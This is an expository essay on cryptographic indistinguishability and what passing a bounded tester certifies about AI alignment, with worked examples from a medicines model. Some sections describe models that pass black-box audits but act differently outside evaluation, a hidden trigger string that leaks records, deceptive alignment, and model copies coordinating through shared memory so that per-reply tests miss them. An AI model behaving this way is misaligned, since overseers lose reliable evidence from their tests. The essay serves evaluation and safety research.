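# What Indistinguishability to a Bounded Tester Certifies About Alignment

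## What it means to be unable to tell two systems apart

Two systems are indistinguishable to an observer who, shown outputs from one of them, cannot tell which system produced them. Cryptographers defined this idea precisely in the early 1980s, when they needed to specify what it means for an encrypted message to reveal nothing about its contents. Statisticians study a closely related problem, two-sample testing, in which they test whether two batches of data came from the same source. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on the idea, often without naming it, whenever they release a new system because it behaved like one they already trust.

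In a typical case, a company might train a new AI model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The company already trusts another system for this job, such as an older model with a long clean record or a team of pharmacists. That trusted system is the target. A tester, either a person or an algorithm, receives unlabelled answers and tries to tell the model from the target. If the tester has found no difference by the end of the test, the model passes and the company deploys it.

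The company hopes the pass means that the model is aligned, or roughly that it acts as the people responsible for it would want. Whether the pass supports this conclusion depends a good deal on the tester. A reviewer with ten transcripts can report a pass, and so can a laboratory with a data centre and a copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it computes). Any exact claim therefore has to name a tester class, which is the set of all testers that stay within a stated limit on computation, access and samples.

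### Advantage and total variation distance

Take a single question, such as whether a patient may double a dose. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can draw different replies, and a system's behaviour on that question is a probability distribution over replies. Suppose the tester sorts replies into three kinds, with these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Target | Model | Model minus target |
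|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Declines to answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Asks for more detail | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |

The tester sees one reply and answers "model" or "target". It could, for example, answer "model" whenever the reply is a refusal and "target" otherwise. It would then answer "model" with probability 0.25 when the model wrote the reply and 0.20 when the target did. The tester's advantage is the difference between these probabilities, here 0.05. The difference matters because a tester that always answered "model" would recognise the model every time, but it would give the same answer for the target, so its advantage would be zero.

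A better rule returns "model" on refusals and on requests for more detail. The two probabilities are then 0.40 and 0.30, and the advantage is 0.10. No rule does better, because this one returns "model" on exactly the replies that the model gives more often than the target does. Choosing between rules by a coin toss only averages their advantages.

The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest advantage any tester could have from one sample, even with unlimited computation. For distributions P and Q over a list of outputs, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, which in the table is ½(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. The distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no output can come from both. If a fair coin decides which system replies, the best tester names the right one with probability ½ + ½(0.10), or 55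 percent. More replies would improve those odds.

The number depends on what the tester records. Sorting full replies into three bins can hide a difference between two systems but cannot create one. For example, the systems could agree on every row of the table even if one of them names a dangerous dose whenever it answers.

### Three ways for two systems to match

The strictest relation between a model and a target is identity, where both give every output the same probability. Their total variation distance is then zero, and no tester can distinguish them with any number of samples. Closeness in total variation distance is weaker: the distributions may differ, but no tester, even one with unlimited time, gains more than a small advantage from a single sample. Computational indistinguishability requires only that efficient testers have a negligible advantage, so it allows the total variation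 distance to be large.

The definition goes back to Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), which describes two opponents of an encryption scheme with limited computing power. A "message-finder" looks for two messages whose encryptions might be told apart. A "line-tapper" then receives an encryption of one of the two and tries to tell which message it hides. The line-tapper succeeds on a pair if its probability of outputting 1 differs between the two messages by more than one over some polynomial. The scheme is secure if no message-finder of feasible size can find a pair on which the line-tapper succeeds.

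Yao's *Theory and application of trapdoor functions* (1982) approached the question from information theory, studying the information that someone can reach "through a feasible computation". A Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986), later proved that two security definitions by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Yao are essentially equivalent, which is some reassurance that the notion does not depend on one choice of wording.

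In its modern form, as Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, gives it, the definition concerns two sequences of distributions, Xₙ and Yₙ, one pair for each size n. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient randomised algorithm D and every polynomial p,

|Pr[D(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Yₙ) = 1]| < 1/p(n) for all sufficiently large n.

Here D is the tester, the output 1 is one of its two verdicts, and the left-hand side is its advantage.

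An AI model differs from a source of strings because the tester can choose what to ask it. Cryptography also defines indistinguishability for this situation. In Goldreich's account of pseudorandom functions, the tester sends inputs of its choice to a function whose description it cannot see, reads the answers, and tries to tell whether the function runs on a short secret seed or is truly random. The same definition applies when a model and a target replace those two functions, with the tester's advantage computed over the whole exchange of questions and answers.

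### Security parameter and negligible advantage

The n in the definition is the security parameter, usually the length in bits of a secret key or seed. The designer can increase it to make attacks harder. "Efficient" means that the running time stays below some polynomial in n, such as n² or 50n⁷. The honest user's program must run within one fixed polynomial, but the tester may use any polynomial. The tester may therefore be more complex than the system under test, as the primer *Pseudorandom Generators* points out.

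A function of n is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n³ is not. Goldreich draws the line there because a rare event should stay rare when someone repeats the experiment as often as is feasible. For large n, an event with probability 1/n³ will almost certainly happen at least once in n⁴ attempts, a polynomial number, while an event with probability 2⁻ⁿ remains unlikely over any polynomial number of attempts.

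### A generator that is far from random and looks random

A pseudorandom generator shows how much statistical and computational indistinguishability can differ. It is an efficient deterministic procedure that turns a short random seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a uniformly random string of the same length. For example, a generator might stretch 128 random bits to 256.

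There are 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits. The generator has only 2¹²⁸ seeds, and each seed yields one output, so it can produce at most one in every 2¹²⁸ of these strings. A tester with unlimited time could run the generator on every seed, list the outputs, and return "generator" whenever the string it is given is on the list. It would always return "generator" for a string from the generator, and would do so for a truly random string with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 in 10³⁹. Its advantage, and so the total variation distance between the two distributions, is at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸, which is very close to the maximum of 1.

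A machine that tried a billion billion seeds every second would need more than ten trillion years to complete that test. If it stopped after 2⁸⁰ seeds, already a huge computation, its advantage would be roughly 2⁻⁴⁸. A cleverer tester might exploit some pattern in the outputs instead of searching. Calling the generator secure means claiming that no efficient tester can do this.

One construction in Goldreich's survey helps explain why people accept such a claim. It multiplies two large primes, each leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4, to get N. It then takes a secret number that is a perfect square modulo N, outputs its last binary digit, squares the number modulo N, outputs the last binary digit of the result, and so on. Goldreich proves that any efficient tester that could tell these digits from random ones could be turned into an efficient method for undoing the squaring. By a theorem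 of Michael Rabin, which Goldwasser and Micali restate, that method could be used to factor N efficiently, a problem mathematicians have worked on for centuries.

All of this assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard, on average, to invert. Goldreich explains that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would imply that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are slow to solve, and Goldreich thinks such a proof would be considerably harder to find than one of P ≠ NP alone.

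In November 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In response, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. His confidence had earlier fallen from 97 to 95 percent when the same two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long hard problems take to solve.

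Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported that no AI system had publicly shown an ability to break widely used modern encryption. But they also quoted Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI laboratories were holding back cryptographic results. Good generators are still strongly believed, but not known, to be secure.

### Asymptotic and concrete statements

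The definition with "all sufficiently large n" is asymptotic. It describes what happens as the security parameter n grows, but guarantees nothing at any particular value of n. The function n¹⁰⁰ · 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, yet it stays above 1 until n reaches about 996, so it is useless as a bound on a probability at n = 128. Similarly, the squaring generator's security proof relies on N being hard to factor, but a computer can factor a 128-bit N in seconds, so the proof gives no protection at that size. Anyone who wants a 128-bit seed needs another design, such as a standard cipher with the seed as its key.

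A concrete definition of indistinguishability sets numerical limits on the tester's resources and advantage. Lecture notes from the University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 7* (2023) call two distributions ε-indistinguishable by size-S circuits if every circuit of size at most S has an advantage below ε. (A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, and its size is a proxy for computing effort.) The general form also limits samples, requiring that no tester using time t and m samples has an advantage above e.

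The Data Encryption Standard (DES), an old cipher with 56-bit keys, shows how much key length matters. Suppose a tester sends one block of zeros to a hidden device, which is either DES under an unknown key or a random shuffling of all 64-bit blocks. The tester tries all 2⁵⁶ keys and returns "DES" if any of them reproduces the reply. A match is certain if the device is DES, but has probability at most 2⁵⁶/2⁶⁴, or 1 in 256, if it is the random shuffling, so the tester's advantage is at least 0.996. The same exhaustive search was infeasible against the 128-bit generator, but 2⁵⁶ trials have been practical since the 1990s.

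Asymptotic and concrete results can also support different conclusions about security. In November 2026 Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, the kind of mathematics behind several new American encryption standards. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which eventually exceeds every polynomial but is still far below exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group judged the advance to be asymptotic in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). If engineers scaled these encryption systems up in a certain way, security against quantum attack would grow much more slowly than experts had thought. At the sizes in the current standards, however, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are already far from feasible.

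The concrete form of indistinguishability is the right one for AI models because a company deploys one model of a fixed size. There is normally no security parameter to increase and no sequence of larger copies along which a tester's advantage could shrink. An asymptotic theorem can still show what is possible in principle, for example that two systems may differ enormously without any efficient tester noticing, but it cannot establish whether the company's own testers, with their budget, would have caught this particular model.

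### Two senses of alignment

The definitions so far compare one system with another and do not involve alignment. Alignment has at least two meanings that matter here. In the behavioural sense, a model is aligned if it behaves acceptably on the inputs it will receive in use. In the dispositional sense, it is aligned if its goals or dispositions would produce acceptable behaviour generally, including in situations that never arise.

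Neither sense guarantees the other. If the medicines model would reveal patients' records to anyone who typed a certain forty-character string, but nobody ever types it, the model is behaviourally aligned but not dispositionally aligned. Conversely, a model with entirely benign dispositions might have learned a wrong dose from a misprinted leaflet and repeat it to every patient who asks, which is unacceptable behaviour even though nothing is wrong with the model's aims.

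*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes observed behaviour from what it calls "latent alignment properties". The paper argues that finite behavioural testing cannot in general uniquely identify these properties if a model can adapt to signs that it is being evaluated. It describes a version of Llama-3, an openly available language model, that matched an aligned baseline in standard black-box audits (which examine only outputs) but followed a different policy outside the evaluation setting. Much of the argument depends on the model's ability to adapt to evaluation, and the conclusion does not apply to models that lack this ability. Still, the Llama-3 example is enough to show that a current model can pass behavioural tests without having the dispositions that its behaviour suggests.

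Indistinguishability measures how closely a model resembles its target. To show that the model is aligned, even in the behavioural sense, we also need evidence that the target behaves well. If the pharmacists give dangerous advice once in a thousand replies, a model identical to them does so too, and it passes every test that compares it with them.

### Three readings of a pass

A report that the tester could not tell the model from the target can mean three things, some much stronger than others. The weakest is that this tester found no difference in these samples. That describes only one occasion, and it would also be true of a tester who never examined the samples.

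A much stronger claim is that no tester in the class can find a difference. This covers every method within the limits, including those nobody has thought of, so running more tests does not by itself establish it. Cryptographers support it with proofs like the one for the squaring generator, which shows that any successful tester could be used to solve a problem they have good reason to think is hard. Goldreich contrasts this with the older practice of calling a sequence pseudorandom because it had passed a fixed set of statistical tests. He notes that passing those tests does not support the belief that an application will run as well on the sequence as on true randomness. Most evaluations of AI models are like that fixed set, because their designers have no theorem about the tests they left out.

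Two systems can differ even if no tester in the class can tell them apart, so the strongest reading of indistinguishability, that there is no difference at all, does not follow. The 128-bit generator is a counterexample. On the usual assumptions, no feasible tester can distinguish its output from uniformly random bits, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is nearly 1.

Goldwasser and Micali also distinguished recognising a difference from finding where to look for it. Under their definition, a secure scheme may contain a pair of messages whose encryptions the line-tapper could tell apart, as long as no feasible search finds such a pair. The medicines model with its forty-character string would be similar. Anyone who typed the string would see at once that this was not the pharmacists' work, but a tester could send questions for years without finding it.

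## What follows when no tester in a class finds a difference

Suppose the company could prove that no tester in a stated class can tell its medicines model from the pharmacists with an advantage above some small number e. Then, if a tester in the class can recognise a particular harm, the model must cause that harm at nearly the same rate as the pharmacists. The model might still differ from them in ways no tester in the class can detect.

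### Using the check as the tester

Let h be a check that reads a patient's question and the reply, and outputs 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. If h stays within the limits on the tester class, it is a tester like any other, with 1 as its verdict "model". Its advantage is

|Pr[h = 1 on the model's reply] − Pr[h = 1 on the target's reply]|,

which is at most e, because no tester in the class does better. These two probabilities are the rates at which the model and the target give harmful replies, so

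model's harm rate ≤ target's harm rate + e.

If the pharmacists give dangerous advice in 0.2 percent of replies and e is 0.1 percent, the model does so in at most 0.3 percent. Over 100,000 questions of the kind the bound covers, the model would give at most 300 dangerous replies on average, compared with 200 from the pharmacists.

The company does not need to know what h is for the bound to hold. For example, doctors may discover next year that two common drugs are dangerous together. A rule that flags replies recommending both is a short program, so a class of all short programs already contains it, and the bound covers it.

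The argument extends to harms that come in degrees. Suppose a program in the class gives each reply a loss between 0 and a maximum L. A tester can compute the loss and output "model" with probability loss/L. Its advantage is the difference between the two average losses, divided by L, so the averages differ by at most L × e. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, if e is 0.1 percent, the model's average loss is within 0.01 of the pharmacists'.

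Some machine-learning theory builds its definitions around this step. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) concerns programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient will have a side effect. Its testers try to tell real outcomes from simulated ones that follow the predicted probabilities. The paper constructs these testers from the losses users might care about and a set of rival prediction rules. If every tester fails, a user can adapt the same predictions to any of those losses and do about as well as the best rival rule.

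The maximum loss L matters, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) object in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that real losses have no obvious ceiling and that people tend to keep the worst events very rare. They would worry much more about an event's probability rising from one in a billion to 1 percent than from 1 to 2 percent. An additive bound treats these two changes as about equal, so it gives little assurance about harms that the target almost never causes.

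### Harms that no tester in the class can recognise

The proof uses h as a tester, so it fails if h is outside the class. If h detects insults, it is in the class, because any reader can spot an insult in seconds. But suppose the model writes a hospital dose calculator that is correct except for one unusual combination of age, weight and kidney function, or summarises the research on a drug and leaves out two unfavourable trials. A reviewer who knew which line or which trials to look at could confirm the fault in minutes. Without that knowledge, they might have to run the calculator on millions of inputs or repeat the literature search, and a class of ten-minute reviews includes neither check. A larger tester class would cover more harms but make indistinguishability harder to establish.

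Imperfect checks are more common than useless ones. Suppose a check never flags a safe reply and flags nine in ten of the pharmacists' dangerous ones, which make up 0.18 percent of all their replies. With e at 0.1 percent, it flags at most 0.28 percent of the model's replies. If it also catches nine in ten of the model's dangerous replies, then at most about 0.31 percent of the model's replies are dangerous. But the model's errors may be more fluent than a tired pharmacist's, and so harder to catch. If the check catches only one in ten of them, the true rate could be as high as 2.8 percent. The bound applies only to what the check flags, so the company needs separate evidence about what the check misses.

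### A faulty target, or no target

The bound is only as reassuring as the pharmacists' own rate of 0.2 percent, which the company has to measure separately. A long clean record is evidence only about harms that someone would have noticed and reported. It would not reveal, for example, that the pharmacists recommend a drug whose side effects nobody has yet connected to it.

With e at 0.1 percent, the bound also requires the model to give dangerous advice in at least 0.1 percent of its replies. A model that never gave any would differ from the pharmacists by 0.2 percentage points on h, and a strong enough test would reject it. A model can fail the comparison by being safer than the pharmacists, so failure alone is not evidence of danger.

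This becomes a serious limitation when companies want work that no person can do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that there is no reason to expect a model trained purely to imitate people to exceed their abilities. The paper prefers models that predict what people would produce under conditions nobody has yet seen, such as a future with more capable researchers. Even these models could not go beyond what some conceivable human could do, and a tester would have no samples from such a future to compare with their output. Sometimes a target is unnecessary because the work can be checked directly, as when mathematicians check a proof step by step without a human proof to compare it with. But advice on how to run a hospital for the next twenty years can't be checked quickly, and there is no superhuman target to compare it with.

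### Imitating people as a safety proposal

If matching a trusted target limits recognisable harm, we might build a safe AI by training it to match a trustworthy person. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, examined this idea in early posts on the website Arbital. *Against mimicry* describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. The copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not plot to take over the world unless its user would.

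Christiano thought some objections were manageable. A person is never literally in a machine's position, but the user could operate the machine by remote control to produce behaviour for it to copy. If the user lacks the skill for a task, the machine could imitate a person who has help from another AI. He saw a more serious problem in the fact that most realistic systems cannot match people exactly, because the best available imitation may then be a bad one.

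In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds in 95 percent of trials and knocks them over in the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. To maximise its chance of doing the same thing as the person, the robot should knock the blocks over every time, because it can never stack them in three seconds. The total variation distance is 0.95 for every robot that knocks the blocks over at least 5 percent of the time, whether it always does so or stacks them slowly in the other 95 percent of trials. Neither measure rewards slow stacking, which is what the trainer wants. So the safety bound is useful when e is small, but reducing a large e does not necessarily make a system safer or more useful.

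Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the person should also adapt. Hugh, a human, and Arthur, an AI, both attempt a task, and Eva, another AI, guesses which of them produced each result. Arthur and Hugh each try to look like the other, but Hugh must always complete the task. In the blocks example, Hugh could slow down to ten seconds, which would give Arthur a success it could copy. The method works only for tasks that Hugh and Arthur can do in ways Eva cannot tell apart. It would fail if Hugh could only walk and Arthur could only crawl, even though both can move.

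Christiano also gives an informal version of the transfer argument. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophe, she can treat it as a sign that Arthur acted. Arthur is trying to pass for Hugh, so it has a reason to avoid catastrophes. By the inequality above, Arthur's rate of recognisable catastrophe is at most Hugh's rate plus the largest advantage available to testers like Eva. The argument therefore depends on Eva being able to recognise the catastrophe and on training having brought that advantage close to zero.

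Cohen and Hutter (2025) offer a stronger defence in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to distinguish from a person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well. Takeover is about as recognisable as a harm can be, so a tester should have little difficulty detecting it. The argument is weaker on the human behaviour to be imitated. Nobody has ever been able to take over the world, so there are no observations of how people behave when they can, and an imitator with greater abilities than humans might face other choices for which there is no human record.

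Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that imitators could be dangerous. One, from David Krueger, is that an imitator could learn from people's competent actions to pursue a goal optimally, and an optimal plan might begin with seizing power. Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data rule this out, since even very careful human work looks nothing like a plan to take over the world just to be sure of success.

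Another argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. One part of the network would have its own goal and let another part imitate people until training ended. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training the part with its own goal would only be approving the imitating part's output, which "a rock could do". Training would therefore tend to gradually remove that part or put its capacity to better use. They concede that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends on the network's design. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns what training tends to produce, so a company could not get the same assurance just by watching the model pass its tests.

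Many deployed systems are not pure imitators. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) consider language models that first learn to predict human text and are then trained for reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. They show that this penalty can fail to control an agent when the predictor is only a model of a trusted person. The predictor is uncertain about that person, so it gives some probability to conduct the person would never choose, and an agent can move towards that conduct while the penalty stays small.

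### From one reply to many

The bound e applies to a tester that sees one reply. If the tester instead receives m independent replies, either all from the model or all from the target, its advantage is at most m × e. This follows from the hybrid argument, which *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2024) traces to Goldwasser and Micali.

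Take m = 3 and write T for a reply from the target and M for one from the model. The sequence

TTT, MTT, MMT, MMM

gets from three target replies to three model replies by changing one at a time. Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the tester answers "model" at each stage. Its advantage, |p₃ − p₀|, is at most |p₁ − p₀| + |p₂ − p₁| + |p₃ − p₂|.

Each of these three terms is at most e. The middle term, |p₂ − p₁|, is the advantage of a one-reply tester that puts the unknown reply in second place, generates a model reply for first place and a target reply for third, and runs the three-reply tester on the result. The sequence is MTT if the unknown reply came from the target and MMT if it came from the model. The advantage cannot exceed e, provided this new tester is still in the class. The same construction works for the other two terms, so the sum of all three is at most 3e.

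Combined with the transfer argument, this covers harms that appear only in a set of replies. For example, two members of a family might each get reasonable advice that contradicts what the other was told. If e is 0.1 percent and a tester with both replies can recognise a contradiction, the model's rate of contradictions is at most 0.2 percentage points higher than the pharmacists'.

The bound weakens as m grows. At e = 0.1 percent and m = 1,000, it reaches 100 percent and no longer limits the advantage. Marcussen and colleagues note that when testers have unlimited computation, the bound improves to 1 − (1 − e)ᵐ, or about 63 percent here. *A Tight Computational Indistinguishability Bound for Product Distributions* (Geier, 2021) proves a version of this for testers with limited computation. Even the improved bound can overstate the advantage. For example, a tester needs on the order of 1/ε²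 tosses, not 1/ε, to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε.

The proof also requires the new tester to supply the missing replies itself. Running the model a few more times usually takes little compute, but a program can't generate new replies from a team of pharmacists. The tester would need stored replies or pharmacists on call, and the limits on the tester class would have to allow for them. Otherwise the new tester falls outside the class and the one-reply bound does not apply to it.

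Goldreich and Sudan (1998), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, show that the bound can fail completely without this condition. For every number k up to a polynomial in the security parameter, they construct a source that efficient testers cannot tell from random with k samples but can with k + 1. In the simplest case, k = 1, each sample is a random point on a fixed line in a finite number system. They choose the line so that every program on an ever-growing list fails to tell one of its points from a random point, and so that it crosses the vertical axis in an agreed half of the possible places. A tester with two samples can compute the line through them and check where it crosses. A line through two random points would cross in the agreed half only about half the time. The hybrid argument fails here because it needs a tester that can produce a second point on the line from the first,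 and no efficient tester can find the line.

### Copies that share memory

Independence between replies matters just as much. Suppose two drugs work equally well and each pharmacist chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The first copy of the model to run each day also tosses a fair coin, but the rest read its choice from a shared log and follow it. Each reply, taken alone, has the same distribution as a pharmacist's choice, so every one-reply tester has an advantage of zero. But ten copies on the same day always agree, while ten pharmacists agree with probability 1/512, so a tester that sees all ten replies has an advantage of about 0.998. Patients could be affected too, since every pharmacy in the city might run out of the same drug at once.

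The hybrid argument fails when copies share memory, exchange messages or follow a common signal. The missing replies then depend on the reply the tester is testing, so it can't fill them in separately. In that case, no bound on single replies, however small, limits what the copies can do together.

The remedy is to treat the whole group as one sample. The tester would compare ten connected copies, while their shared log is running, to ten pharmacists who have their usual contact with each other. A bound on the difference between the groups also applies to any group harm that a tester in the class can recognise, such as a shortage. This test requires more data, since each group provides only one sample, and its result covers only groups of the size and arrangement tested.

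### Errors that grow over a long task

A single copy's steps can also depend on one another, because its actions affect what it sees later. Researchers have studied this most closely in imitation learning, where a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

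Suppose a task has T steps, and in the situations the expert encounters, the learner chooses a different action with average probability ε per step. The chance that it departs from the expert at any point is at most Tε. After a departure it may be in situations the expert never demonstrated, and could make a mistake at every remaining step, up to T in total. The expected number of extra mistakes is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε. For a consultation of 50 messages with ε at 0.1 percent, the bound is 2.5 extra mistakes on average, compared with 0.05 if mistakes did not lead to others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that in some problems the number of extra mistakes does grow this fast.

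The guarantee depends heavily on which situations the comparison covers. If testers see only the model's next message after a transcript written by pharmacists, they learn nothing about how the model continues from its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues instead let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Suppose the learner's error rate in those situations is ε, and a single mistake adds at most u mistakes to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. Over T messages, the learner then makes at most uTε more mistakes than the expert on average. With u = 2 and ε = 0.001, the 50-message consultation has at most 0.1 extra mistakes on average.

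A company can also treat each complete conversation as one sample. If no tester in the class has an advantage above e on complete conversations, and each conversation contains at most T mistakes that a tester can count, the average number of mistakes differs by at most T × e. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses a similar whole-task analysis to show that ordinary imitation can avoid quadratic growth. The result requires, among other conditions, that the learner can represent the expert's policy. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable without further assumptions. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not increase with task length once the rewards were on a common scale. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

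Robots can fare worse, because the steering angle or force they choose almost never matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for a broad class of simple learning methods, small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: choosing several actions at a time, and collecting demonstrations that explore beyond the expert's usual path.

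Most of these results assume that the task restarts, so the learner can try again after a crash. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. They prove that events sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, provided the true demonstrator is among the models it started with. In a simulated travel agency with fussy clients, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

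The theorem guarantees much less than the imitator achieved in the simulation. At the simulation's settings and full length, its bound is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below one over a number with more than 20 billion billion digits. The theorem shows that an imitator can preserve the rarity of bad events without restarts, but a company could not use it to get a useful estimate of the risk from a particular model.

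## How the tester's computing power and access limit the conclusion

A bound on advantage is stronger when it covers more testers. Adding testers to a class can raise the largest advantage any of them achieves, up to the total variation distance, but can never lower it. A bound that holds for a large class therefore also holds for every smaller class inside it.

The medicines model shows how much the choice of tester can matter. On the question about doubling a dose, a tester that only notices refusals had an advantage of 0.05, and one that sorts replies into three kinds had 0.10. Suppose that every answer the model gives names a dangerous dose and that the pharmacists' answers never do. A tester that can look up doses would return "model" for everything except a safe answer. It would do so for all of the model's replies and 30 percent of the pharmacists' replies, giving it an advantage of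 0.70.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, worked out how a pass depends on the testers' size and access. They studied programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient will survive for five years after treatment. A prediction of 80 percent is hard to check because each patient lives through those five years only once, and a detailed medical record makes every patient unique, so there are no identical patients to count. Dwork and colleagues therefore compare outcomes rather than probabilities.

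The tester receives a patient's record i and an outcome, which is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. The outcome is either the real one or the result of tossing a coin weighted to land on 1 with the predicted probability p(i). The predictor is outcome indistinguishable to a tester class, with error e, if every tester A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A(i, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(i, simulated outcome) = 1]| ≤ e.

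Reality is the target here, and the predictor is the model.

A predictor can pass without getting the probabilities right. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and the rest are certain to die, but no efficient tester can work out from the records which are which. A predictor that gives everyone a 50 percent chance then passes, although it is wrong by 50 percentage points about every patient. A tester with unlimited computation could work out each patient's fate and return 1 whenever the outcome contradicted it. It would never return 1 on real outcomes but would do so half the time on simulated ones, giving it an advantage of 0.5. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) explains that the largest advantage of any tester in a class never exceeds the predictor's average error in probability, and that the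 two are equal when the class contains every possible tester.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits the survival program. The board receives a patient's file with an outcome attached and tries to tell whether the outcome is real or simulated. It can have four levels of access to the program, each of which includes everything in the rows above it:

| Access | What the board receives | A check this allows |
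|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Files with real or simulated outcomes | How often smokers survive |
| Predictions | The program's prediction for each patient in the files | Whether patients given 80 percent survive about 80 percent of the time |
| Queries | Its prediction for any patient the board describes | Whether the prediction changes sensibly if the patient is ten years younger |
| Code | The program itself | Which calculation produced a prediction |

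Passing with outcomes only is closely equivalent to a condition that researchers on algorithmic fairness call multi-accuracy. A predictor is multi-accurate for a collection of groups if its average prediction in each group is close to the group's true survival rate. To see the connection, take a tester that returns 1 when the patient belongs to group S and survived. Its advantage is

Pr[patient is in S] × |average prediction in S − survival rate in S|.

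If the tester's advantage is at most e, the gap between the average prediction and the true rate within a group is at most e divided by the group's share of patients. If e is 0.1 percent, the average prediction for a group containing 5 percent of patients is within 2 percentage points of the true rate. For a group containing one patient in a thousand, the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing because no prediction can be off by more than that.

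The connection also works in the other direction. Any tester A defines two groups of patients, those for whom it would return 1 if they survived and those for whom it would return 1 if they died. If the average prediction in each group is within e/2 of the truth, A's advantage is at most e.

Seeing the predictions lets the board catch another fault. Suppose every patient has an even chance of survival, but the program predicts certain survival for half of them and certain death for the rest, using an elaborate rule unrelated to health. The average prediction is about 50 percent in every simple group, so the program is multi-accurate. But the board can return 1 whenever the prediction matches the outcome. Simulated outcomes always match, because they are drawn from predictions that are certain, while real outcomes match half the time, so the board's advantage is 0.5.

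To pass at this level, the program must be multi-calibrated, meaning that among the patients in each group who receive a prediction of v, a fraction of about v survive. Dwork and colleagues prove that multi-calibration and indistinguishability with visible predictions imply each other, with some loss of precision, when the groups and testers have similar complexity.

### A modest model can pass

A predictor can pass at these two levels while being much simpler than reality. Suppose the testers are circuits of size at most s. Dwork and colleagues prove that, whatever process produces the real outcomes, some predictor of size at most a constant multiple of s/e² passes against all of them.

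The proof starts with a predictor that assigns everyone 50 percent, then corrects it repeatedly. If some tester in the class can tell the predictor's outcomes from real ones with an advantage above e, that tester's verdicts show which predictions to raise and which to lower. Each correction reduces the average squared error of the predictions by at least ¾e². That error starts at no more than ¼, so there can be at most 1/(3e²) corrections. The process ends only when no tester in the class has an advantage above e.

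Each correction adds two copies of a tester and some arithmetic, which together take at most about 3s gates. The finished predictor therefore has roughly s/e² gates, which is about 100 times the size of a tester if e is 10 percent and 10,000 times if e is 1 percent. This size does not depend on how complicated the real process is.

The theorem applies directly to a medicines model that answers yes or no, with the pharmacists' answers in place of nature's outcomes. Suppose patients ask whether two drugs are safe together, and the pharmacists decide by running a long simulation of the body's chemistry. Half the pairs are dangerous, and no tester in the class can predict which. A model that answers at random then passes against testers that see one question and one answer, even though half its answers are wrong. A model that ran the full simulation would pass too. The company can't tell from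 the test which of these models it has.

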